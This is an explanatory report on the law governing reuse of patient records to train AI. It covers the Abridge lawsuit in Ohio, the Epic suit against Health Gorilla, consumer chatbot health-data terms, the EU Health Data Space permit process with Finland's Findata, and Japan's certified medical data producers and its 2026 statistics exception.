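A mother identified in court papers as Jane Doe is suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that it used Abridge to record her children's visits without meaningful consent. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported the federal complaint on 27 November. According to Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the visits included mental health care, and the mother claims that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products. She says the hospital left out details of this training when it sought consent from some parents. She wants damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool.

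The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputed the allegations and stressed its compliance with HIPAA. In an earlier WHIO report, when about a quarter of the hospital's providers used Abridge, a nurse practitioner said staff had to get consent from each patient or parent first. The allegation about training and the hospital's claim of compliance could both be true if the contract had a de-identification clause and Abridge followed it before training on the children's conversations. Parents who had agreed to a note-taking tool would still have reason to feel misled.

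Van Alstin also writes that the case "has been awarded class-action status", which is almost certainly a mistake. Under the federal class action rule, as published by the U.S. Court of International Trade, a judge must decide by order whether to certify a class after someone has sued on its behalf. Van Alstin's article appeared on a Sunday, two days after WHIO reported the filing, and WHIO's report mentions no such order. The confusion probably arose because lawyers call a suit a class action from the day they file it. As of early December 2026, the mother had proposed a class, the hospital had publicly denied her claims, and no ruling on either side's account had been reported.

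#### What the courts may ask

State law will matter a great deal. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. Federal law generally accepts the consent of one participant, who could be the clinician, unless the recording is made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Ohio's law is similar, so the Dayton case may depend more on what the hospital and Abridge did with the recording afterwards than on the recording itself.

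Two lawsuits over the analysis of telephone calls had different outcomes. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a dental patient's claim against Heartland Dental and its phone provider, RingCentral, over AI software that recorded, transcribed and analysed calls, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* explains. But her suit relied only on federal law, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Holland & Knight also describes a case about Invoca, a company that analyses business calls, in which the judge let an eavesdropping claim proceed. The plaintiffs had alleged that Invoca could use the data for its own purposes and did so, and the judge thought the alleged capability was enough for the claim to go forward.

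If courts apply that reasoning to examination rooms, a vendor that keeps the right to train on the data would look more like a third person listening in than a tool the doctor uses. A hospital could then reduce its legal risk by removing that right from the contract, an incentive HIPAA does not give it.

Patients may not be able to find out much about how their recordings are used. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington state judge ruled in 2026 that a patient has no right to the audio because it serves administrative purposes and resembles handwritten notes. Patients can read the finished note, as Saucedo did, but it won't show whether the conversation went into a training set.

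### False claims of treatment

A vendor with a contract has a known customer, but on the national exchange networks, a company can request a patient's records by declaring that it is treating her, even if she has never heard of it. The networks, Carequality and the federally backed TEFCA, exist so that an emergency doctor can see what another hospital recorded. They depend on HIPAA's permission to share records for treatment without the patient's authorization. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* explains that the frameworks don't vet requests themselves. The companies that connect members to the networks are supposed to do that.

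One of these companies is Health Gorilla. In January 2026, the records-software company Epic, the health systems Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial, and the technology provider OCHIN sued it and several of its clients in a federal court in California. Pennic (2026) reports that nearly 300,000 patient records were allegedly taken from Epic's customers, plus an unknown number from other sources, including the Department of Veterans Affairs.

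The plaintiffs say the clients set up shell companies with fictitious websites and sham provider numbers, claimed to be treating patients, and marketed the records to lawyers seeking people to join mass injury suits. Since real clinicians send information back to the networks, the clients allegedly returned junk documents to look genuine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*, the plaintiffs point out that these documents could mislead a doctor who later relied on them. They also allege, according to HIPAA Journal, that when others on the network grew suspicious of one company, the people behind it moved on to a new one.

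Health Gorilla has asked the court to dismiss the case. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, argues in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* that bypassing the networks' own procedures could destabilise systems that hundreds of millions of patients depend on. According to HealthLeaders, the company says it cooperated voluntarily with months of investigations. Epic's spokesperson replied that the motion rests on a "lack of actual knowledge" of wrongdoing. That may be a good legal defence, but it is awkward for Health Gorilla because its job includes checking its members.

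In part of its case, Epic accused SelfRx, which helps people manage chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped those claims in June and that SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records. The motions to dismiss were pending in March (National Law Review, 2026), and no ruling on them had been reported by early December.

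Epic also has commercial interests in who gets access to records. In 2024, Epic and Particle Health, another company that retrieves records through the networks, disputed whether some of Particle's customers were really providing treatment. Particle then sued Epic, accusing it of abusing its market power. Epic called the claims baseless, as WPR reported.

Nobody in the Health Gorilla case alleges that the defendants trained AI models. But a developer who wanted identifiable records could make the same false declaration, and a hospital answering thousands of automated requests would see nothing unusual in it. When a request is made, the network checks only the declared purpose. Only an investigation of the recipient would reveal what happens to the record afterwards.

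### Chatbots that read the patient's own records

Some patients share their own medical records with a chatbot, either by uploading test results for it to explain or by connecting it to their hospital account. HIPAA usually doesn't protect what they share, because it covers organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers, along with firms working for them, and the chatbot company is usually none of these. The hospital's copy of a record stays protected, but the chatbot company's copy usually does not. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

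If a hospital signs a business associate contract with an AI company and offers patients the company's chatbot as part of its care, HIPAA applies to the records the company handles for the hospital. Different rules can apply to a patient who uses the same model without going through the hospital.

For everyone else, whether a company may train on the records depends on its terms. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space where users can connect their medical records, and promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. Anthropic made a similar promise that month about health data that users connect to its chatbot, Claude. These promises apply only to those features. Under both companies' terms at the time, a blood test pasted into an ordinary consumer chat was covered by the general settings, which allowed training unless the user switched it off.

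The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a company's broken promise about data use as deception, and it has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. It also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users when they disclose health information without permission. In 2023 it used this rule against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had shared users' health information with advertisers, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. These powers apply after a company has broken its promise, which users would struggle to notice because they can check whether the training setting is off but can't see the dataset.

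## Access permits under the European Health Data Space

On the American exchange networks, a company can obtain a patient's record by declaring that it is treating her. Under the EHDS, it must apply to a public authority, which examines the purpose before anyone hands over data. If the authority approves the application, the hospital must supply the data the permit covers. This obligation helps developers, because the GDPR lets a hospital share records for research but doesn't require it to.

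### Two sets of rules for the same record

The final text of the regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), treats patient records differently depending on who uses them and why. Doctors providing care open a record under the patient's name, including from another EU country through the MyHealth@EU network. Approved users who reuse records for other purposes work with coded or anonymised data, and a separate network, HealthData@EU, transmits applications for access between countries.

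Patients also have separate controls for care and reuse. A patient can hide all or part of her record from health professionals and look up who opened it and when. She can opt out of reuse. If she hides her psychiatric history from her dentist, it can still enter research datasets, and if she opts out of reuse, an emergency doctor can still read her record.

### From the catalogue to the application

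Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a model that finds early lung tumours on chest scans. It needs scans from about 200,000 patients, each linked to any cancer diagnosis in the following three years, and no single hospital has enough scans.

A company seeking a permit starts with a public catalogue of datasets. Organisations that hold health data must describe their datasets to the national access body and check the descriptions at least once a year. This duty applies to hospitals, disease registries, research institutes, and companies that develop health products or wellness apps. Individual researchers and very small firms are exempt unless national law includes them.

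These organisations must make 17 categories of data available, including health records, insurance claims, genetic data, readings from medical devices and data from wellness apps. The Lyon company may have the same duty. If it has built its own collection of patient scans for research, a competitor could apply to use them. The duty also covers data containing trade secrets, but the access body must protect those secrets and refuse access if a serious risk to them remains.

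Datasets that received public funding must also carry a quality label covering, among other things, how complete the data is, how well it represents the population and whether anyone has examined it for bias. Developers have good reason to read the label, since a model trained on scans from one university hospital may work badly in a rural clinic.

The company then applies, naming the people who will work with the data, explaining the intended use and expected benefit, and describing the scans by source and period. It also lists the software and computing power it will need, because it can work with the data only inside a secure processing environment. If some of the scans are in Portugal or Finland, the company still files one application, and HealthData@EU forwards it to the access bodies there. Each body makes its own decision and may choose to recognise another body's permit.

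The company also needs legal grounds under the GDPR. For Article 6, it can often rely on a legitimate interest. Article 9 was the harder obstacle for the vendor in the sepsis example, which had neither the patients' consent nor a specific law permitting its use of the data. The EHDS is such a law. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025) state that the regulation provides the safeguards Article 9 requires. An applicant with a permit therefore doesn't have to ask the patients for consent, and member states may not add a consent requirement.

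### Six purposes and five prohibitions

The company must show that it needs the data for at least one of the six purposes in Article 53. The list is closed, so the access body has to refuse any application that fits none of them.

| Purpose | Who may obtain data |
| --- | --- |
| Public interest in public or occupational health, such as disease surveillance and patient safety | Public bodies |
| Policymaking and regulation in health or care | Public bodies |
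| Statistics on health or care, such as official statistics | Public bodies |
| Teaching in health or care at vocational or higher level | Any applicant |
| Scientific research related to health or care | Any applicant |
| Improving care and treatment with the help of other patients' data | Any applicant |

Article 53 classes algorithm training as scientific research, alongside "development and innovation activities for products or services". The research must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals, and it must either contribute to public health or the evaluation of health technologies, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. A model that finds tumours easily meets these conditions, but one that predicts which patients will pay their bills late would not.

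Article 54 then prohibits five kinds of use, even for someone who holds a permit:

- decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data, if the effects are legal, social, economic or similarly significant
- worse terms in jobs, insurance, credit or other services, and other discrimination based on the data
- advertising and marketing
- developing products or services that may harm people or society, such as illicit drugs, alcohol, tobacco, weapons and anything designed to be addictive
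- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law

Few applicants will openly state a forbidden purpose. The most detailed advice on detecting one comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health agencies prepare for the EHDS. In *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*, Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) advise access bodies to look at what an applicant will do with the data. In their example, a drug company may not use prescription data to market to doctors in hospitals that rarely prescribe its products. It may use the same data to study how treatment varies between health systems, if it wants to develop a better medicine and doesn't later use the results for marketing.

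The advice treats addictive products more strictly. It says health data access bodies should refuse a vaping company that wants respiratory data to make its device less carcinogenic if the project also helps it keep customers. The bodies should also consider foreseeable later uses, including those elsewhere in the applicant's corporate group. The advice is not binding and does not represent the European Commission's position.

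A trained model makes these prohibitions harder to apply. Suppose an insurer's subsidiary trains a model to predict heart disease in a genuine research project, and the insurer later runs it on its customers' medical questionnaires to set premiums. Article 54 targets discrimination "on the basis of the health data obtained", so the insurer could argue that it based each premium on a questionnaire and not on records obtained under the permit. A court might well reject that argument, but the access body would do better to ask about such plans before it issues the permit.

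### When AI training counts as research

Andacheh and colleagues point out that the final regulation, unlike an earlier version, does not treat AI as a purpose of its own. They conclude that training an algorithm is allowed under the research heading only if the project really is scientific research and serves the aims in Article 53. An applicant can't establish this by working at a university or ticking a box. The access body should examine the project's aim, methods and scope, and ask for documents that it can verify. A suitable combination might include:

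- a research protocol with a recognised method, perhaps registered in advance
- the source of funding, such as a competitive grant
- supervision by qualified researchers
- approval from an ethics committee
- a plan for handling the data
- evidence that other experts have reviewed the project

Innovation projects can qualify too, including commercial ones, but they need a scientific method, with clear hypotheses or aims in the public interest. The Lyon company would have a good case if it set out to test whether its model finds tumours earlier than radiologists do and whether it still works at hospitals that supplied no training data. Its case would be weaker if it only wanted to run 200,000 more scans through a product it already sells. Andacheh and colleagues' borderline example is a project of this sort, which trains an existing AI system and adds little new knowledge.

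They also admit that it's unclear how far an access body can decide whether something is research without judging whether it is good research. They suggest bringing in scientific advisory boards. Sharing results counts towards research status under the EDPB's draft guidelines, and the EHDS makes it a legal duty. Users must publish their results or output in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing the processing. The regulation doesn't specify whether a trained model is an output that the company must publish, or whether a paper on its performance is enough.

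The last purpose, improving care, offers a developer another route. A hospital might use a language model to improve its workflow, for example, but AI innovation can't be the aim. Andacheh and colleagues describe a developer that builds a prognostic tool with research data, puts it into use, and then applies again under this purpose to update it with data from recent patients. The sepsis vendor from the earlier example could use this route to improve its alert with records from many hospitals. It would have to show a direct benefit to care, which is easier with clinical staff involved.

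It is hard to distinguish such an update from AI innovation. A developer whose project looks weak as research will be tempted to call it an update, because improving care does not require a research protocol.

### Permit, delivery and deletion

The access body has three months from receiving a complete application to decide, and can extend this by three more. It checks the purpose, the amount of data, the legal basis, the applicant's expertise and the planned safeguards. If the application meets every condition and poses no unresolved security risk, the body must issue the permit. It can't refuse a project because it considers another more valuable.

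Because anonymised data is the default, the body also has to decide whether the company needs pseudonymised data. For the Lyon project, the body could link each scan to the later diagnoses itself and then remove the codes. The company would probably reply that it needs dates, ages and earlier scans of the same patient, and that this combination could identify people. Many developers who work with detailed records could make the same argument, so pseudonymised data may become normal for AI projects.

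The permit sets out the data, the purpose, the authorised people, the duration, the fees and any special conditions. The access body then requests the scans from the hospitals, which have three months to deliver them, or six in justified cases. The body has another two months to provide access, unless it specifies a longer period. The company might therefore wait eight months after submitting a complete application to access the data, or 14 months if the body and the hospitals use their full extensions.

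Access bodies may charge fees for assessing an application, even if they refuse it, and for preparing the data. They may also pass on the hospitals' costs. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available. Countries may offer reductions to groups such as university researchers, public bodies and very small firms in the EU. The body must give an estimate before it issues the permit, and a company that withdraws at that point pays only the costs already incurred.

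During the project, the company is the controller of the coded data, and the access body is its processor. The company may not try to identify anyone in the data. If its model finds a tumour that a radiologist missed on an old scan, the company must tell the access body, which informs the hospital. The hospital then tells the patient or her doctor under the conditions set by national law, unless she has asked not to know.

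A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more. The data in the secure environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. The body may keep the formula used to assemble the dataset so that the dataset can be rebuilt later. The deletion rule does not apply to a model that the company has already lawfully taken out of the environment.

### Opting out and its exceptions

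Under the EHDS, each country must give patients a simple way to opt out of reuse, and patients can reverse that choice later. Permits issued after a patient opts out cannot include her data if her records can be identified in the dataset. A hospital that no longer needs to know whose data it holds does not have to keep identifying details just to honour an opt-out.

An opt-out doesn't affect permits already issued, so the Lyon company could keep using her scans for the rest of a ten-year permit. If the body then extends the permit, it is unclear whether the company may keep using her data, because the regulation doesn't address whether an extension counts as a new permit.

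Member states may also pass laws that allow access to the data of people who have opted out. The applicant must be a public body with a public health mandate, or an organisation that carries out public health tasks or works on a public authority's behalf. It must need the data for one of the three purposes reserved for public bodies, or for research that serves important public interests, and must have no other timely and effective way to get it. The recitals mention rare diseases and emerging health threats as examples. The Lyon company could not use this exception for its own product, but a company commissioned by a health ministry to train a model for a rare disease might be able to.

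### The timetable and companies outside the EU

The regulation entered into force on 25 March 2025, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) records, but most of it applies later:

- **26 March 2027:** The regulation begins to apply in general. By this date, member states have to name their access bodies and the Commission has to adopt standard forms for applications and permits.
- **26 March 2029:** The reuse rules start for most kinds of data, including health records.
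- **26 March 2031:** They extend to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and surveys, and data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health.
- **26 March 2035:** Countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU.

The Lyon company could apply for scans in 2029 but would have to wait until 2031 to combine them with the patients' genomes. Countries may also set stricter rules for genetic and molecular data and for data from wellness apps and biobanks (collections of human samples that researchers use).

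Some foreign companies may be able to apply before 2035. Access bodies may accept an application from a company established outside the EU if its country has joined HealthData@EU, or if the Commission has formally found that the country gives EU applicants access on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. The second option doesn't depend on joining the network. An American company would need such a finding for the United States, which could be difficult because the country has no national permit system to compare. It might instead apply through a subsidiary established in the EU, since these conditions concern only applicants established outside it.

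### Findata's record

Finland has operated a permit system since 2020. Its Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data took effect in May 2019 and created a permit authority, Findata. The programme of Vitalis (2023), a Swedish e-health conference, describes it as the world's first one-stop shop for such permits. According to ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare*, it also helped inspire the EHDS.

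Findata decides on permit applications when a project combines registers from several organisations or uses data from private care providers. *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a notice from Quantify Research, a consultancy that carries out studies with routine health data, gives the authority's figures for 2024. Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, so its backlog probably shrank. It granted 114 new permits, amended 183 existing ones and decided 22 requests for statistics. The median decision took 82 days and the fastest took ten.

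The median is slightly under the three months that the EHDS allows, which suggests that the limit is realistic for a small country with experience. But half of the decisions took longer, and applicants can't start work until the data arrives. Larger countries will also need far more staff. At the same rate per head as Finland, which has about 5.6 million people, Germany would issue about 1,700 new permits a year.

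AI developers often find during training that they need another variable or a few more years of data, and under the EHDS they would have to apply to change the permit. If they change permits as often as Finnish users do, access bodies will spend more time on existing projects than on new ones.

#### AI projects in Finland

Findata has supported work of this kind. ICT&health reports that Jaakko Lähteenmäki's team at the Finnish institute VTT used Finnish health data to develop a method for recognising strokes quickly. The team also works on systems that identify patients at increased risk of conditions such as cardiovascular disease. Quantify's figures do not separate AI projects from other research. The EHDS should produce better numbers, because access bodies must report every two years how many digital health products and AI applications developers have built with the data. They must also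 report the average time from application to access, which is more useful to an applicant than the time to a decision.

Finland's experience is a limited guide to commercial AI because its law is narrower than the EHDS. According to Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service portal, applicants can get pseudonymised data for scientific research, statistics, planning and reporting by authorities, and teaching material. The Finnish act also permits data use for development and innovation, but the portal does not list that purpose, so those projects can get only aggregated data. A company that wanted individual records to train a product had to present its work as scientific research. The EHDS treats product development as part of research, so its access bodies will have to judge borderline commercial projects that Findata could reject more easily.

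#### Complaints and reform

*The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a summary by the Helsinki law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, reports complaints from Finnish users that centralising applications in Findata was too slow and created bottlenecks, that fees were high, and that invoicing was complicated. International projects had trouble because no secure environment outside Finland met the act's requirements.

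The Finnish parliament changed the law in late 2025, and most of the changes have applied since May 2026. Applicants who need data from several public organisations can now apply either to Findata or to the organisations themselves. Large register holders, such as the national health institute, may combine and prepare data from several sources. Findata can allow processing in a foreign environment after assessing the risks. Fees must be transparent, though the reform doesn't aim to lower them. Each organisation now invoices the user directly.

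Finland abandoned part of its centralised system three years before the EU's version starts, and some of that change may not last. Under the EHDS, applications go through an access body, and the recitals call for a single invoice. The regulation allows Finland to name several access bodies, but one of them would have to coordinate the others.

### Consent, breadth and delay

One objection to the opt-out is that patients who say nothing have not agreed to anything, and many will never hear about the system. The recitals defend the opt-out as a balance between patients' control over their data and researchers' need for complete datasets. If the law required consent, datasets would leave out everyone who did not reply to a consent request, and those people are unlikely to be a random sample. A tumour model trained without them could perform worse for patients like them.

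This is a good argument for including people by default, but not for giving them only one choice. In a survey presented by Vitalis (2026), respondents broadly accepted reuse for scientific research and for improving care. Fewer than half thought business development was an important goal, and there was little support for giving private companies access for research. Over half agreed that people have a responsibility to share data if it enables treatments that benefit everyone, although respondents also strongly defended their right to control it. Article 71 doesn't require countries to let patients refuse commercial use alone, so a patient willing to share data with a university but not a company may have to refuse both, unless her country offers a more specific choice.

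Critics also object to the breadth of "scientific research", which the recitals say should be read broadly to include privately funded work and the training of AI. The recitals also express the hope that research will lead to products at affordable and fair prices, but no permit condition concerns price. The documents that access bodies may demand and the list of prohibited uses help more against careless applicants than against dishonest ones. Andacheh and colleagues report that in some countries, people linked to the tobacco industry obtained data for studies presented as research into the causes of cancer. They also report that other applicants gained access to restricted datasets by describing projects with no real connection to COVID-19 as "post-COVID" research. They say access bodies usually detect only significant or systematic misuse.

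The EHDS addresses complaints about delay through deadlines, a single application and a simplified procedure. Under the simplified procedure, a country may recognise a hospital as a *trusted health data holder*, which assesses applications for its own data and proposes a decision to the access body. This saves the access body work but doesn't guarantee applicants a faster decision. The hospital has two months for its assessment and the access body has another two for its decision, so the total is one month longer than the normal limit before extensions.

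The regulation lets access bodies fine organisations that deliver data late, but Article 68 sets no consequence for an access body that decides late. The recitals also allow bodies with limited resources to put public institutions ahead of private ones, so companies may wait longest. Cross-border projects face a further delay because each country keeps its own rules on ethical review. Andacheh and colleagues note that applicants can't yet submit a single ethics application for several countries.

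Long waits for permits would affect patients as well as developers. A hospital and a company that don't want to wait a year can still share data under a contract, and then neither the EHDS opt-out nor its public register of permits applies.

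## Japan's certified producers of medical data

Japan also puts an intermediary between hospitals and developers, but the intermediary is a company. Under the EHDS, a public access body will decide on every project. The Japanese government instead approves the company, called a *certified producer*, which collects the records and supplies altered data to universities, drug makers and others. The system took effect in 2018, eleven years before the European reuse rules start.

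Japan's system of certified medical data producers is an exception to the country's general privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. That law requires an organisation to get consent before it passes personal data to a third party or acquires sensitive data such as medical histories (A&O Shearman, *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*, 2026). Few researchers could get consent from several hundred thousand people, so in 2017 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a special law for medical research and development. The law, usually called the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, replaces consent with notice and an opt-out.

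In one respect, Japan's rules for using medical data in care are stricter than its rules for sending data to certified producers. *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* (Ochiai, 2026) describes a national service through which hospitals share referral letters, discharge summaries, test results and other core information. A hospital may put a patient's information on the service without asking her, but another hospital needs her consent to read it. To send her whole record to a certified producer, a hospital only has to notify her and give her time to object.

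### From the hospital to the producer

Suppose a man has an abdominal scan in Kobe, and a year later surgeons in Osaka remove a tumour from his pancreas. A developer would like both records, linked, because the surgical record shows what the scan should have revealed.

The Kobe hospital must first notify the patient and the government. Under the *Act on Anonymized Medical Data and Pseudonymized Medical Data* (2017), available in an unofficial English translation on the government's Japanese Law Translation site, the notice must name the hospital, explain that a certified producer will receive his data for medical research and development, list the items in the data, and describe how he can refuse. The government publishes the hospital's notification. According to the Cabinet Office's *次世代医療基盤法の施行状況と今後の対応について* (2024), a set of slides on how the law is working, the law requires notice to each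 person in advance, so a poster in the waiting room wouldn't be enough.

The patient can then tell the hospital to stop sending his records to the producer. If he has died, his children, grandchildren or certain other relatives can do so. The hospital must give the person who refuses a document confirming the request and keep a copy, so that person has proof if the data later appears in a dataset. A producer may not accept records from a hospital that skipped the notice, or records of patients who refused. A refusal only stops future deliveries, and the Act has no specific rule requiring the producer to remove records it already holds.

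If a patient doesn't object, a hospital may send a certified producer his record with his name on it. The producer needs names, or something equivalent, to link a scan in Kobe to an operation on the same patient in Osaka. It can also request records from another certified producer. Before accepting any data, it must check who the supplier is and how the supplier obtained the data, and keep a record of both. It then removes or replaces the identifying details and supplies the result to users under contract.

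Hospitals don't have to take part. Since the Diet amended the Act in 2023, they are supposed to make an effort to cooperate, but the ministers can't order them to send records. Under the EHDS, by contrast, a hospital must supply the data that a permit covers. A Japanese producer has to persuade each hospital to notify its patients, deal with refusals and export records, so the producer's datasets depend on which hospitals agree.

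### What the government certifies

Four ministers are responsible for certification: the prime minister and the ministers for science, health and industry. They must consult the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, before they certify anyone. Only a corporation can apply. The ministers check three main things:

- **Its record.** The company must not have received a fine under privacy law, or lost a certification, in the past two years. Similar conditions apply to its officers and key staff.
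- **Its competence.** It must be able to acquire medical records, organise them and process them properly. The application describes its methods, and it needs approval again to change them, apart from minor changes.
- **Its security.** It must have measures in place against leaks, loss and damage, and be capable of carrying them out.

Certification standards are strict because a producer holds named records from many hospitals, and one leak could expose them all. The producer may use the records only to prepare data for medical research and development. It may share the identifiable originals only with another producer, with certified contractors or in a few cases such as emergencies. It may not match its anonymised data against other information to identify people, even though it also holds the named records. An employee who hands over a database of confidential records without good reason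 faces up to two years in prison, and the company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

Users of anonymised data need no certification. They may not try to identify anyone or obtain the deleted details, and the ministers can inspect them and order them to correct violations. The Act has no closed list of purposes like the EHDS's six, and no procedure for the ministers to approve individual projects. The producer, which has a commercial interest in supplying data, therefore first decides whether a project counts as medical research and development.

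Foreign companies can obtain certification, but the ministers can only request that a company operating from abroad correct a violation. If it doesn't respond, they can withdraw its certification. Most of the offences involving misuse of the data also apply to acts committed outside Japan.

### Coded data since April 2024

The 2017 law allowed producers to supply only anonymised data, which nobody should be able to restore to the original record. Producers therefore had to delete or blur whatever made a patient stand out, including extreme test results and the names of rare diseases. This matters little for a study of common drugs, but it removes the diagnosis a developer needs to train a model to recognise a rare cancer.

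Anonymised data was also poorly suited to regulatory submissions, because a drug company must expect someone to check its evidence against the original charts, and nobody can trace properly anonymised data back to them.

The 2023 amendment, in force since April 2024, added pseudonymised data. The producer still removes names and identification numbers but can leave in unusual values and rare diseases, according to the outline of the amendment published by Japanese Law Translation. Someone who knows that a patient has a certain disease could therefore sometimes find that patient in the dataset. To address this risk, the amendment restricts the data to users who have their own certification, based on their record, competence and security.

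A certified user may use the data only for medical research and development, and may not identify or contact patients. It may generally share the data only with another certified user in a joint project or with a regulator to get a product approved. A university that wants to bring in a start-up must therefore wait until the start-up is certified, unless the start-up never handles the data.

The amendment also reduces patients' rights over pseudonymised medical data. Under the general privacy law, people can ask to see their data, have it corrected and, in some cases, stop its use. These rights don't apply when a certified producer or user handles the pseudonymised data, so patients' main opportunity to influence reuse is before the hospital sends the record.

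#### Tracing a record for the regulator

The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews applications to sell drugs and devices in Japan. If a company submits coded data showing that a drug works, and PMDA doubts one patient's test result, PMDA can investigate the producer. The producer may then re-identify the patient and check the result against the original record, but the company doesn't learn who the patient is. The Act also allows re-identification for equivalent investigations by foreign regulators.

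Article 35(3) of the Act gives the producer the power to re-identify, and so does the Japanese text in the outline of the amendment. The English text in the same document gives this power to certified users, which is a translation error.

This matters to AI developers seeking approval for a diagnostic product. The Act mentions applications to sell pharmaceuticals and lets the ministers add other procedures by order. Developers of diagnostic software should check that their kind of application is covered before relying on the data as evidence.

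### Producers and users so far

The government certified the first producer, the Life Data Initiative, in December 2019, more than a year after the law took effect. An organisation set up by the Japan Medical Association followed in 2020, and a third, FAST-HDJ, in 2022.

Certified users came later still, almost a year after the new rules took effect. RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute, has been certified since 28 February 2025. A few days after that, AstraZeneca announced that it was the first company with a "Type I" certification, one of the categories for users, according to Pharma Japan's *AZ Wins Certification to Allow Use of Pseudonymized Medical Info* (2025). Drug companies have a clear reason to seek certification, since they can use the data in applications for approval.

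It is harder to find out how many patients the system covers or whether anyone has trained an AI model with its data. The Act requires the ministers to publish the certifications and the hospitals' notifications, so outsiders can see who collects the records and where they come from. The Act doesn't require a public list of projects like the one access bodies must keep under the EHDS. A patient could therefore learn that his hospital supplies a producer but not that a company used his scan to train a model.

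The government considers the present arrangements insufficient, and in September 2025 it set up a study group to design an overall framework for reusing medical data. At the opening meeting, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *第１回 医療等情報の利活用の推進に関する検討会* (2025), Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, said the aim was to make reuse run more smoothly. The group published an interim report in January 2026 and hoped to settle its main conclusions by the summer, according to the minutes of its ninth meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第９回医療等情報の利活用の推進に関する検討会* (2026).

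Better data may make the certified route more attractive. Since the 2023 amendment, producers have been able to supply anonymised records that approved researchers can link to the national insurance claims database. Ochiai reports that the government is also preparing nine public databases for use in coded form, including for linked analysis with coded data from certified producers. The service that hospitals use to share records for care is due to become another of these databases, so records shared for treatment would also be available for reuse.

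### The exception for statistics

While the study group was meeting, the Diet passed an amendment to the general privacy law that lets developers avoid certified producers altogether. The amendment passed on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later. The government has yet to choose a start date for the main provisions, but they must take effect by mid-July 2028. Some of the tougher criminal penalties apply from 17 January 2027.

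The amendment removes the need for consent when an organisation provides personal data to someone who will use it only for "statistical creation". *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe, 2026), a newsletter by the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe, explains that this means analysing a large body of information to find its trends or characteristics, with a result that is not information about an individual. The activity must also be one that the Personal Information Protection Commission has listed in its rules as posing little risk, but the commission has not written these rules yet.

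The government told the Diet that AI development can count as statistical creation, but not every project qualifies. In Watanabe's reading, it depends on whether the output returns to a particular person. Training a model on a large dataset to learn general patterns can qualify. Scoring job applicants generally can't, and an AI tool that estimates someone's health risks and shows them the result needs careful examination.

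This test is hard to apply to a diagnostic model, which learns general patterns from past patients but is meant to assess individual new ones. The developer can argue that training and use are separate steps and that only training relies on the exception. This argument assumes that a trained model is a kind of statistic, which is doubtful if the weights retain details of individual patients.

#### Does it cover hospital records?

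Accounts of the amendment give different impressions on this point. Ochiai, writing about the bill in May, describes an exception for "publicly available sensitive personal information" and adds that organisations may provide other personal information whether or not it is public. From that description, a hospital could conclude that the exception does not cover its records, which are sensitive and not public.

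The confusion comes from two separate permissions in Article 30-2. Paragraph 1 lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent if it is already public, such as an illness someone described in a newspaper interview. Paragraph 5 lets an organisation provide personal data to a third party for statistics, and Watanabe notes that this permission is not limited to public information. On 12 May a member of the lower house asked about medical histories that were not public and still had names attached. The government confirmed that organisations could provide and acquire them without consent for statistical purposes.

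Votes in the upper house support the same reading. The committee rejected a proposal from three opposition groups to remove sensitive data from the exception. It then adopted a resolution asking for new guidance on passing on medical histories, a request that would have been pointless if the exception didn't cover them. The exception therefore covers hospital records, even though patients have never made them public.

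#### Conditions

The hospital and the developer have to meet several conditions:

- The developer must use the data entirely for statistical creation, and must need it for that purpose.
- Both must publish their names and a description of the work. The developer has to keep this information public and up to date for as long as it handles the data.
- They must agree in writing that the hospital is providing the data under this exception.
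- The developer must stay within the published description, keep the data secure and generally not pass it on. It can't use the same exception to supply someone else.
- A developer abroad must have a system that meets Japanese standards.

Patients don't receive individual notice, and the conditions don't include an opt-out. A patient who wants to know whether a company has his scan would have to look for the announcement. Both houses asked the commission to collect and publish information about such projects, which would help patients if it led to a searchable list.

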